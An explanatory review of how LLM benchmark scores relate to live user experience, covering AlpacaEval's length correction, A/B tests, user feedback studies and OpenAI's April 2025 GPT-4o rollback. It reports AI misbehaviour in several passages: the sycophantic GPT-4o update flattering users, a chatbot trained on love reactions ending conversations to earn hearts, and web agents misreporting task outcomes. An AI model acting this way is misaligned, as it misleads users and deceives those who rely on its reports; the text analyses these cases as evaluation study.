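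In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the judges penalised long-winded answers when they had no rubric, but the GPT-4 judge used for AlpacaEval tended to favour them. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo, the test's baseline model, either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The concise version won 22.9% of comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed version won 64.3%. A developer could therefore have gained many points with the same model just by making its answers longer.

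The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψγ*)

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. In the formula, *θ* is the model's overall advantage over the baseline, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The number *φ* measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. The number *γ* measures how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* accounts for the tested model being better or worse at difficult instructions.

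After estimating these numbers, the researchers set *d* to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer and *φ* is 0.6. The length term is then 0.6 × tanh(1) = 0.46, which gives a raw win rate of 61%. Removing the length term lowers the win rate to 50%.

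The correction reduced the range of GPT-4 Turbo's scores from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also moved an older GPT-4 model that wrote short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard and several open models with long answers down eight. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the bias.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People also tend to favour longer answers, so agreement with Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, would not prove that the length bias was gone. In a test of spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) reports a length bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people.

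The bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including a Llama model, favoured answers padded with extra text, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter version and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Every judge usually chose a complete answer over a shorter one that had been cut off. An estimate of *φ* from one judge's verdicts should therefore not be used to correct another's.

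Even if the estimate is right, the correction can remove some real quality, because the regression includes an answer's length but not the reason for it. One answer may be longer because it includes a step that the other leaves out. The correction also leaves the judge's other weaknesses in place. Dubois and colleagues found that largely uninformative outputs could still score much higher than they deserved.

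The correction also doesn't check whether an answer is as long as the user wanted. If a teacher asks for three sentences about the Moon and both models write ten, the two answers are equally long and the length term is zero. The judge would have to detect that both answers exceed the limit.

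## Benchmark scores against live experiments with users

Programs, model judges and annotators all score answers that nobody has used yet. A company that runs an assistant can also run an A/B test. It randomly gives some users a candidate model and others the current one, then compares how the two groups behave over a week or so. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from what the company changed.

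A/B tests can also show how far to trust an offline score, meaning one calculated without users. A company has to score many candidate models before their A/B tests, then check whether those with larger gains offline also have larger gains with users. A single test is not enough, since a model with a better score may please users for an unrelated reason.

No published study seems to have measured how scores on IFEval, IFBench or a similar test relate to the results of live experiments with users. Researchers have done this for other offline scores. One team at Meta has also published instruction-following scores and A/B results for the same series of models, but did not calculate how the two are related.

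### Engagement, reactions and satisfaction

Most A/B tests measure behaviour. Engagement is how much people use a product, for example how often they come back. A reaction is a quick response to one answer, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Satisfaction is how well users feel served, which a company usually has to ask them about.

Users' reactions and return visits don't always reflect whether a response was correct. A teacher might tap the heart on a friendly summary that wrongly attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, then return a few hours later, annoyed, to ask for a correct one. The company records a positive reaction and a returning user, but not the annoyance. Another teacher, who got a correct summary the first time, may close the window without reacting and not come back for a week.

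### An audit of 489 predictions

In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared offline predictions with live results for 489 pairs of candidate and control models from 27 experiments on a deployed assistant.

Their offline score estimated how likely a user was to start a new session within six hours, not how well a model followed instructions. The researchers, who work at Meta, trained a classifier on logged conversations to make this estimate. They had each candidate answer 4,832 fixed prompts, averaged the classifier's estimates and subtracted the control's average. To predict how engagement would change over seven days, they used a formula that combined this difference with three other inputs: whether the candidate belonged to a higher, lower or equal tier of capability and, as the paper's supplement indicates, the length of the answers and how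 heavily they were formatted.

The fairest test uses 203 of the comparisons, from 13 experiments that began after the researchers had fixed the formula. They also calculated the offline scores before any user saw the candidates. The other 286 comparisons include some from experiments that the researchers had used to develop the formula. The researchers did not fix the analysis in advance, and they decided to report results by tier after they knew the outcomes.

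The formula makes a prediction only when its margin of error excludes zero. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if the A/B test found a statistically significant change in the same direction. They summarised the results with F1 scores:

| Comparisons | Number | F1, classifier alone | F1, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch after the formula was fixed | 90 | 0% | 77.2% |
| Second batch | 113 | 34.3% | 81.1% |
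| Second batch, different tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Second batch, same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

The formula made 75 predictions in the second batch. 58 matched a significant live change, and 17 were for comparisons where the A/B test found no clear change. The formula never predicted the wrong direction, whereas the classifier alone did so 31 times.

Most of this advantage comes from the tiers. In 22 comparisons between models from different tiers in the first batch, the classifier predicted that engagement would rise, but it fell. Including the tier in the formula corrected all these errors. A formula that used only the tier, with the same margins of error, reached an F1 score of 97.8% on that batch, better than the full formula. Developers already know which tier a model belongs to, so this part of the result provides little evidence about the value of testing its answers.

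Comparisons within a tier are a harder test and probably a more useful one, because the team uses the score mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts. The formula made 54 such predictions across both batches, and 25 matched a significant live change. Its small advantage over the classifier alone could be due to chance.

The number of comparisons also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 113 in the second batch came from only eight experiments, one of which supplied 36. Comparisons within an experiment often share a control model or users. When Li and colleagues gave each experiment equal weight, the F1 score fell from 81.1% to 63.0%, partly because two experiments with one comparison each scored zero.

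They also examined five other offline evaluators that the company used, a mix of model judges and rule-based checkers. On a set of 157 comparisons, these had F1 scores between 0% and 46.7%, while the engagement formula scored 72.4%. Li and colleagues do not describe what the five evaluators measured, so some may have tested instruction following. Their low scores do not show that they judged quality badly, because an evaluator that correctly rewards accurate answers will still predict engagement poorly if accuracy has little effect on how soon people return.

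Another result suggests a limit of tests that score only one answer, as IFEval does. In an exploratory analysis of 130 comparisons, scoring each candidate's next answer to 1,000 selected prompts gave an F1 score of 68.2%. When a simulated user continued each conversation for three more turns, F1 rose to 81.9%, but after eight it was 76.2%. The researchers chose the best conversation length using the same data, and on a broader set of 218 comparisons the gain was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. Longer conversations may therefore help, but the evidence is not yet strong.

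### Twenty experiments on GitHub Copilot

A team at Microsoft found no offline score that reliably predicted live results for a model that suggests code while a programmer types (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*). The offline scores did not measure instruction following, because the programmer gives no instruction and the model has to guess the next edit.

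The team used five offline benchmarks:

- Simulation Tests replay recorded editing sessions and score the suggestions against examples that people have labelled good or bad.
- Augmented HumanEval removes code from a working program and runs tests on the model's replacement.
- Output View Kind records what kinds of suggestion the model makes and how often it makes none.
- Pseudo-Online Evaluation has a model judge estimate whether programmers would accept or reject each suggestion.
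- Qualitative Must-Haves consists of 19 cases based on earlier failures.

Gong and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 20 completed A/B tests, ten in each of two phases of development. None of the associations they present was statistically significant after they adjusted for the number they had tested.

The most promising benchmark was Pseudo-Online Evaluation. Users tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from candidates with a higher ratio of predicted acceptances to rejections. The rank correlation between this ratio and dismissals was −0.71 in the first phase and −0.45 in the second. But the 95% interval for the second phase ran from −0.92 to 0.34, so the true relationship could be strong or absent.

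Scores on Simulation Tests correlated more strongly with dismissals (0.84 and 0.60) than with accepted suggestions (0.25 and 0.05). A model that makes more suggestions has more chances both to match a good example in the benchmark and to interrupt a user, so the score may partly reflect how often the model makes suggestions.

These results do not show that the benchmarks are useless. With at most ten experiments per phase, only a very strong relationship could have passed the adjusted threshold. The team also used offline tests to decide which candidates reached an A/B test. If this removed the weakest candidates, the remaining scores would lie closer together, making a real relationship harder to detect.

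The Copilot results may differ from those of Li and colleagues partly because Li and colleagues had their clearest successes when comparing models in different tiers. Successive versions of one Copilot model are more like their comparisons within a tier. Li and colleagues had also fitted their formula to earlier A/B results, while most of the Copilot benchmarks test particular skills or known faults.

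Some of what the Copilot users experienced did not depend on the model. When the team tested its final model against the existing system, users dismissed 12.2% more suggestions. The team then tested the same model with changes to the editor, such as not showing an ignored suggestion again in another form, and users dismissed 10.1% fewer than with the existing system. Both results only just reached the usual standard for significance, and neither would after correction for the 12 outcomes measured. When the team tested only the rule about ignored suggestions, with the model unchanged, dismissals fell by 22.4%, an effect that no benchmark scoring only the model's output could have predicted.

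### Predicting "love" reactions

An offline score can predict a specific live behaviour very well if developers build it for that purpose. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a "love" reaction, shown as a heart. This score does not measure instruction following, and it is poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

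To check the score, Han and colleagues averaged it over 10,000 fixed prompts for each of ten versions of the chatbot, none of which they had trained to attract love reactions. The correlation between these averages and the change in love reactions in each version's A/B test was 0.95. Even with only ten versions, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

Han and colleagues chose love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. Users whose share of love reactions on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up. These associations do not show that earning more love reactions makes people stay. The researchers also say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

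The researchers then used the score as a reward. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the love score, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

| Weight on love score | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
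| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score is an offline estimate from a model trained on annotators' preferences, and only the love reactions come from users. At the highest weight, the chatbot became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and began to end conversations for no reason. In one exchange, it answered each of several meaningless messages with a goodbye. Users often leave a love reaction when saying goodbye, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data.

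This is over-optimisation again, but unlike in the experiments on checkable constraints, the love score correctly predicted that real users would give more hearts. It failed only as a measure of answer quality. The paper's introduction says that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which does not fit the 16% drop in helpfulness.

Love reactions are also rare. Before the change, about 1 in 1,000 answers received one, so a 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, so a change in the overall rate may reveal little about people who asked for a table or a 200-word letter. Han and colleagues recommend using the score to screen new models only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy, safety and instruction following.

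### Instruction violations and engagement

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published evidence on instruction following. It describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

The team measured instruction following offline with IFEval and with the share of answers that broke a character's instructions, for example by using the wrong tone or dropping a personality trait. For the second measure, employees and experts chatted with the characters and mildly challenged them, and a model judge checked the answers for violations.

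Violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, despite a temporary rise in version 5. IFEval scores rose from about 75% in version 2 to 84.8% in version 7, although the paper's abstract gives a starting figure of 59.2%. Even version 7 scored slightly below the general assistant model the team started with, which scored 87.5%, so the training had not made the model better than the original at following checkable constraints.

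Engagement also rose with seven of the eight models released after the launch. The team measured its breadth, which is how regularly people used the characters during the test week, and its depth, which is how much those people used them. Version 14, for example, raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2% over the previous version.

Nie and colleagues conclude that improving engagement and improving instruction following need not conflict, and their results support this. But the results do not establish whether better instruction following caused any of the rise in engagement, and they do not calculate a correlation between the two. Their detailed violation figures stop at version 8, where the main series of A/B tests begins. Before the launch, they ran A/B tests only on versions 2, 3 and 4. Violations fell over those three versions and engagement rose with each, but the samples were small,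 and some of the gains could have been due to chance.

On a broader set of prompts that covers all 15 versions, violations fell from about 27% to 16%. Even a close match between this trend and engagement would be hard to interpret, because many other things changed between versions. The characters became less preachy and refused fewer harmless requests, and version 9 could generate pictures, which alone raised breadth by 1.7%. Two measures that both improve over time will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

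Version 12 shows that an offline score can mislead even a team that checks it regularly. The team's reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, the highest share so far, but on only 43.7% of a separate set of internal prompts. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning of overfitting.

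Companies with records of past A/B tests could, with little extra work, run IFBench on the models from those tests and check whether differences in score match differences in user behavior. Overall engagement would be a poor measure for this comparison. How often users repeat a request or complain that the model ignored a constraint would be closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

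A release can turn out badly even after good offline scores and a good A/B test. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

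Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved in ordinary use:

- Offline tests generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI does not give the scores or say whether they included a test like IFEval, and none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.
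- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

The other results were positive, so OpenAI released the update despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, its staff saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

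OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The same kind of feedback was one of the measures in the A/B test, so the test was partly checking whether users would reward the behaviour the company had just trained the model to produce. A thumbs-up from new users can show that this training worked without showing that the behaviour was good for them. Someone who asks for an opinion on a risky business plan may enjoy being told it is brilliant, and the plan may take months to fail. In its first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

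After the episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before general release.

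OpenAI later ran some of the promised tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. An offline test of one specific behaviour thus came close to predicting how much that behaviour would decline with users. This is a single comparison, and it does not measure how satisfied the users were.

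In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a set of test conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had been studying emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update but had not made it part of the release process. The new tests cover a known problem, and the next problem may again be one that no test measures.

### Personalisation

Offline tests usually give a model each prompt with no memory of earlier conversations, but ChatGPT can store facts about a user and draw on them later. OpenAI said that this memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

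In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) argue that personalisation makes the deployed model differ from the one that developers test. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models without any user history. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, four came from tests of knowledge and ethics, and none tested instruction following.

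Answers varied much more between users' accounts than between models without a history. When the prompt asked for five companies, the models without a history recommended Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for the users' chatbots. This variation could be an improvement, since people want different recommendations. It is more worrying on a medical question with one correct answer, where the users' chatbots between them chose all four options, including some that the models without a history never chose.

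The size of the problem is uncertain because the researchers deliberately picked knowledge questions on which the models already gave varying answers. A chat app may also use a different system prompt and settings from the API, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids the differences between apps. They gave the models histories or profiles for ten simulated users and asked them 514 questions from MMLU, the knowledge test. Scores varied more between simulated users than between repeated runs without a history, and Gemini scored lower for every simulated user than in any of those runs. The variation was similar in size to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard.

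Instruction-following tests could be affected at least as much, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. If a user has told the assistant to keep all its answers short and later asks for an essay of at least 400 words, the assistant has to recognise that the new request overrides the old preference. This conflict never arises in IFEval. Memory can also help. If an assistant remembers that a teacher's class has already studied orbits, it can write a better summary of the Moon's phases from the same request.

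An A/B test includes these effects, because people use the candidate model with their own histories. But the result averages over everyone in the test, so a model can win even if it is worse for some people. Li and colleagues did not break down their results by language, place or type of user. They warn that their offline score could screen out a candidate that would have helped a small group of users.

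## Benchmark scores against what users say

Companies can also learn about satisfaction from what users tell them. Pressing a dislike button, complaining in the chat or filling in a survey expresses an opinion more directly than coming back the next day. But most people do none of these things, so the results depend heavily on who responds.

### Predicting real users' reactions

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when a user is unhappy. It uses more than 70,000 logged interactions with a popular Chinese assistant, from users who had agreed to share their data. Most of the researchers work on Tencent's Yuanbao assistant.

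In one test, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user's feedback on the last answer was positive or negative. There are 1,000 answers of each kind. All 26 models recognised liked answers much more often than disliked ones. The table shows four of them, along with a judge that the researchers trained on about 17,000 other answers with user feedback:

| Judge | Liked answers recognised | Disliked answers recognised | Overall accuracy |
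|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | 61.5% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.7% | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 49.3% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.7% | 11.6% | 55.6% |
| Trained judge | 82.1% | 72.4% | 77.2% |

Users liked half of these answers. Judgments from Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the 26 models, would have put the figure at 64%, and those from DeepSeek V3 at 94%. A developer who estimates user satisfaction with an ordinary model judge will therefore probably overestimate it.

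Three people with call-centre experience each tried the same task on 50 answers and were right 66% to 74% of the time. They recognised 72% to 76% of the disliked answers, so they did not overestimate user satisfaction as the models did, but they were no more accurate overall than the best model. It seems hard for any outsider to tell from a transcript how the user felt. The accuracy of five models rose by an average of 4.5 points when Hong and colleagues told them to infer the user's likely knowledge, goal and mood before deciding.

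### What people complain about

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 describe what was wrong with each of the 1,000 disliked answers, then grouped the descriptions and checked them by hand. The most common fault was verbosity (34.3%), followed by incomplete tasks (24.8%), misunderstood intent (11.5%) and factual errors (11.0%). Failure to follow an instruction or format accounted for only 2.8%.

Users may care about instruction following even if they rarely complain about broken constraints. An assistant that leaves a task unfinished or misunderstands it has also failed to do what the user asked. The requests behind the disliked answers averaged only 26 Chinese characters, which leaves little room for explicit constraints such as a word limit. Users who set no limit can still find an answer too long. The disliked answers averaged 836 characters and the liked ones 748, even though the requests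 behind the disliked answers were shorter. IFEval and IFBench do not test whether a model can judge the right length.

The follow-up study *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,000 cases from a Chinese assistant's logs. Verbosity, misunderstood intent and incomplete tasks made up 63.8% of the failures, while factual errors made up only 6.8%.

These percentages describe complaints, so they do not show how often the assistant makes each kind of mistake. The researchers started with 71,221 sessions in which the user gave explicit negative feedback. They used a panel of language models to remove cases where the request was at fault, then balanced the remaining cases across 12 kinds of task.

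Complaints probably understate factual errors in particular, because a user has to notice an error before complaining about it. A teacher who believes that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases has no reason to complain about an answer that says so. Suppose that 100 answers are too long and another 100 contain a false statement. If every user notices the length, one in five notices the false statement, and half of those who notice a fault report it, the company receives 50 complaints about length and 10 about errors.

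Hong and colleagues also had seven assistants answer the UXBench Pro requests again. A judge trained on users' choices rated 55% of the new answers satisfactory when the original fault was a factual error, compared with 33% for verbosity and 32% for formatting. By this estimate, the assistants are worse at fixing the faults users report most.

### People who give no feedback

Users rarely press the dislike button. In a sample of 40,000 sessions for the original UXBench, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes, about one for every 600 sessions. So they also looked for indirect signs of dissatisfaction, and found 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 reworded ones and 199 complaints in the chat.

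Another sign was a reply that came too soon for the user to have read the answer, meaning within 30 seconds for answers of more than 200 characters and within 0.15 seconds per character for shorter ones. But someone who finds what they need in the first line also replies quickly. Repeated requests are ambiguous too, since a teacher who wants a similar summary for another class may send almost the same message again. The researchers had a language model check the cases these rules flagged, but its judgments were also guesses about what the user was thinking.

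Results from UXBench Pro suggest that quiet users may want different things from vocal ones. The researchers classified users by the likes and dislikes they had given over 30 days. Each of the seven assistants then answered every request twice, once with a short profile of the user (including age group, region and education) and once without. The trained judge, which also saw the profile, predicted which answer the user would prefer:

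| Type of user | Predicted to prefer the personalised answer |
|---|---|
| Expressive | 62.8% |
| Critical | 61.3% |
| Lenient | 43.9% |
| Silent | 39.5% |
| Light feedback | 38.1% |

Silent and light-feedback users made up 65.6% of the sample. A company that listened mainly to its expressive and critical users would conclude that personalisation helps, even though most of its users might be happier without it.

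These are a model's predictions, and nobody asked the silent users what they thought. Even the silent users are in the sample only because they had a session with negative feedback, so the sample leaves out people who never react.

### Ranking assistants with a trained judge

UXBench also ranks assistants by having models write new answers to 4,900 requests whose original answers users had disliked. The judge trained on user feedback scored the new answers, which no user saw. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 57.1% of its answers rated satisfying, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.2% for GPT-5.5.

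For nine models, the researchers repeated the exercise with prompts from AlpacaEval, ArenaHard and WildBench, another test built from real requests. They describe the rankings as broadly consistent with UXBench. Based on their figures, the rank correlations with UXBench are about 0.73 for ArenaHard, 0.60 for WildBench and 0.50 for AlpacaEval. These are only moderate, and very uncertain with nine models. GPT-5.5 came second on AlpacaEval's prompts but tied for seventh on UXBench.

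The same trained judge scored every answer, so this does not compare benchmark scores with user satisfaction. Any bias in the judge would affect all four rankings and make them look more alike. However, UXBench's requests are in Chinese and the researchers chose difficult ones, which could make the rankings differ even if the judge were perfect.

UXBench Pro gives a stronger reason to doubt the ranking. It includes 800 pairs of answers for which users had indicated a preference, for example by choosing between two answers shown to them. A judge similar in design to the one in UXBench, which scores one answer at a time, picked the preferred answer only 52.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Ordinary model judges reached 55% to 65% accuracy, and a judge trained to compare two answers reached 76.9%. Ten human annotators averaged 82.7%, although people had checked the pairs beforehand,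 which may have removed the most puzzling ones.

When Hong and colleagues used the better judge to compare the seven assistants' answers in UXBench Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro came last. It had ranked first in the other study, which was by an overlapping research team. The two studies used different requests and compared partly different models, but the reversal still suggests that rankings of user experience depend a good deal on the judge.

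### Paying people to rate everything

Researchers can avoid the problem of users who give no feedback by paying people to give an opinion on every result. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 computer science researchers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork and interviewed for 90 minutes each. The participants brought five papers that reflected their interests and three research questions of their own.

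Participants tried MyScholarQA, a system that searches scientific papers and writes a report. It first used each participant's papers to build a profile of their interests. It then suggested ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a topic, and the participant chose which suggestions it should follow.

The system had done well in offline tests with simulated users. For example, a model judge rated 97% of the statements in its profiles as consistent with the papers they cited. The real participants made 1,044 judgments about the profiles, suggestions and reports, and were satisfied in 73% of cases and dissatisfied in 27%. Users of the Chinese assistant pressed dislike in about 0.16% of sessions. The products and the things people rated are too different for a direct comparison, but the size of the gap shows that the absence of a dislike is weak evidence that a user was satisfied.

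Balepur and colleagues found nine common complaints that their offline measures had missed. Some profiles turned a feature of one paper into a general claim about the researcher. Some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much. Of the complaints about the reports, 38.0% were about vague content, 22.8% about instructions the system had partly ignored, and 10.1% about factual mistakes.

The team then checked whether four model judges could predict these reactions. For each complaint type, they matched every disliked item with two the same participant had liked. The judges received the material the participant had seen, a definition of the problem and six examples. A judge that always answered "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the four did significantly better than that on any of the nine types. Giving them fewer examples, or just asking whether the user would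 be satisfied, made little difference.

The judges were clearly unreliable, but they may have had some ability that the experiment was too small to detect. The figures imply that the smallest sets had only about 54 items. With so few, a judge would have to be right about 80% of the time to beat the two-thirds baseline at the usual significance level, and the researchers used a stricter one because they ran many tests.

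The participants were also unusual in that all of them did computer science research and more than half used similar tools every day. They rated the reports during a single session, before using them for any work. Some trusted the system too readily. When it highlighted nothing for one of their chosen instructions, they assumed no relevant material existed, rather than that the system had made a mistake.

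### Ratings before and after checking

A user who is satisfied on first reading may change their mind after checking the result. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of change with simulated users. It gave 74 web tasks, such as sending an email or comparing products, to agents based on nine models. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played users with different backgrounds, such as a retired person or a manager with a deadline. It reworded each task as that person might, answered the agent's questions and rated the result from 1 to 5.

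When the task was to change something on a website, the simulated users gave a second rating after seeing what had changed. On failed tasks, the average rating fell from 3.55 to 2.39, and the share of tasks they thought the agent had completed fell from 56% to 27%.

Part of this drop comes from the design of the experiment. Some simulated users asked to review a message before the agent sent it, so the agent correctly stopped at a draft. The checking program counted this as a failure because the original instruction said to send the message. The simulated users could also see that instruction, and their average rating for such cases fell from 3.69 to 1.86. In a comparable group of failures where users had not asked the agent to stop, the average rating fell from 3.25 to 2.42.

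Misleading reports seem to explain some of the high first ratings. In that second group, the simulated users gave an average rating of 3.47 when the agent misreported the outcome and 3.13 when its report was accurate. A company that collected ratings immediately would therefore slightly favor agents that misreport outcomes more often.

Real users would presumably also be less satisfied after finding that an email was never sent, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Two human annotators rated some of the same results. Their ratings exactly matched the simulated user's in about 37% of cases before the check and in 32% to 36% after it. Li and colleagues warn that simulated ratings cannot replace feedback from real users.

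In the same experiment, agents met 68.9% of a task's requirements on average when they received the original benchmark instruction, but only 44.1% when a simulated user made the request in its own words. Some of the difference arose because the simulated users left out requirements that were still scored. But even when an agent met every requirement, the simulated users gave it the top rating only 62.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the original wording. Most benchmarks use complete, carefully written instructions, which are easier to satisfy than requests from people with their own habits and worries.

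### A survey of seven products

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI products in late 2025. They received 388 responses, but their satisfaction figures come from a main sample of 237, and not everyone in it rated every product. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5:

| Product | Ratings | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 |
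| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 |
| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 |

The researchers found no significant differences in user satisfaction among the top three products, which they see as evidence of "a gap between benchmark rankings and user satisfaction". However, their analysis did not include any benchmark scores, and they list that comparison as future work. If the three products' models had similar scores on the relevant benchmarks, similar satisfaction would be expected.

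The survey also does not show that the top three are equally satisfying. If the groups of raters were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between Claude and ChatGPT would run from about −0.33 to 0.37 points. The survey could easily have missed a real difference as large as the 0.27 points between ChatGPT and Gemini.

Another problem is that people rated products, while benchmarks score models. A rating of ChatGPT may cover several models as well as the interface, price and usage limits. On average, ChatGPT users rated the interface as the most important reason for choosing the product.

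The ratings also depended on which AI tool people had used first. Those who started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16, while those who switched to it from another tool gave it 2.82, a larger gap than between any two products. About 72% of ChatGPT's raters had started with it, but only 29% of Claude's had started with Claude. If 29% of ChatGPT's raters had started with it, its average would have been about 3.2, so the near tie may partly reflect who answered.

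Awan and colleagues recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks, and about 80% of respondents used AI daily. They asked only about products respondents had used in the previous six months, so people who had stopped using a product earlier could not lower its rating.

Respondents also described what frustrated them most, and their answers differ strikingly from the complaints in UXBench:

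| Complaint | Disliked answers in UXBench | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 34.3% | 7.6% |
| False information | 11.0% | 22.4% |
| Ignored instructions or format | 2.8% | 7.6% |
| Refusals and content filtering | 0.9% | 15.3% |

The two groups used different products in different countries, and the UXBench team removed conversations with sexual or violent content, which probably included many refusals. Timing may also matter. A user who presses dislike is reacting to an answer they have just seen, and can tell immediately if it is too long. Someone filling in a survey thinks back over months, and may remember an invented citation that they discovered only later. If so, a developer who relied on dislikes would put too much effort into shortening answers and too little into making them accurate.

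Larger surveys have mostly asked which models people use. Awan and colleagues cite one from 2025, in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked nearly 2,000 US technology workers. No representative survey from 2026 seems to have compared satisfaction with benchmark scores. A company could make this comparison by contacting a random sample of its users, whether or not they had ever given feedback, and recording which model had answered them. It could ask for a rating straight away and again a week later, when a teacher who had asked for a summary, for example, would have had time to find out whether it was right.
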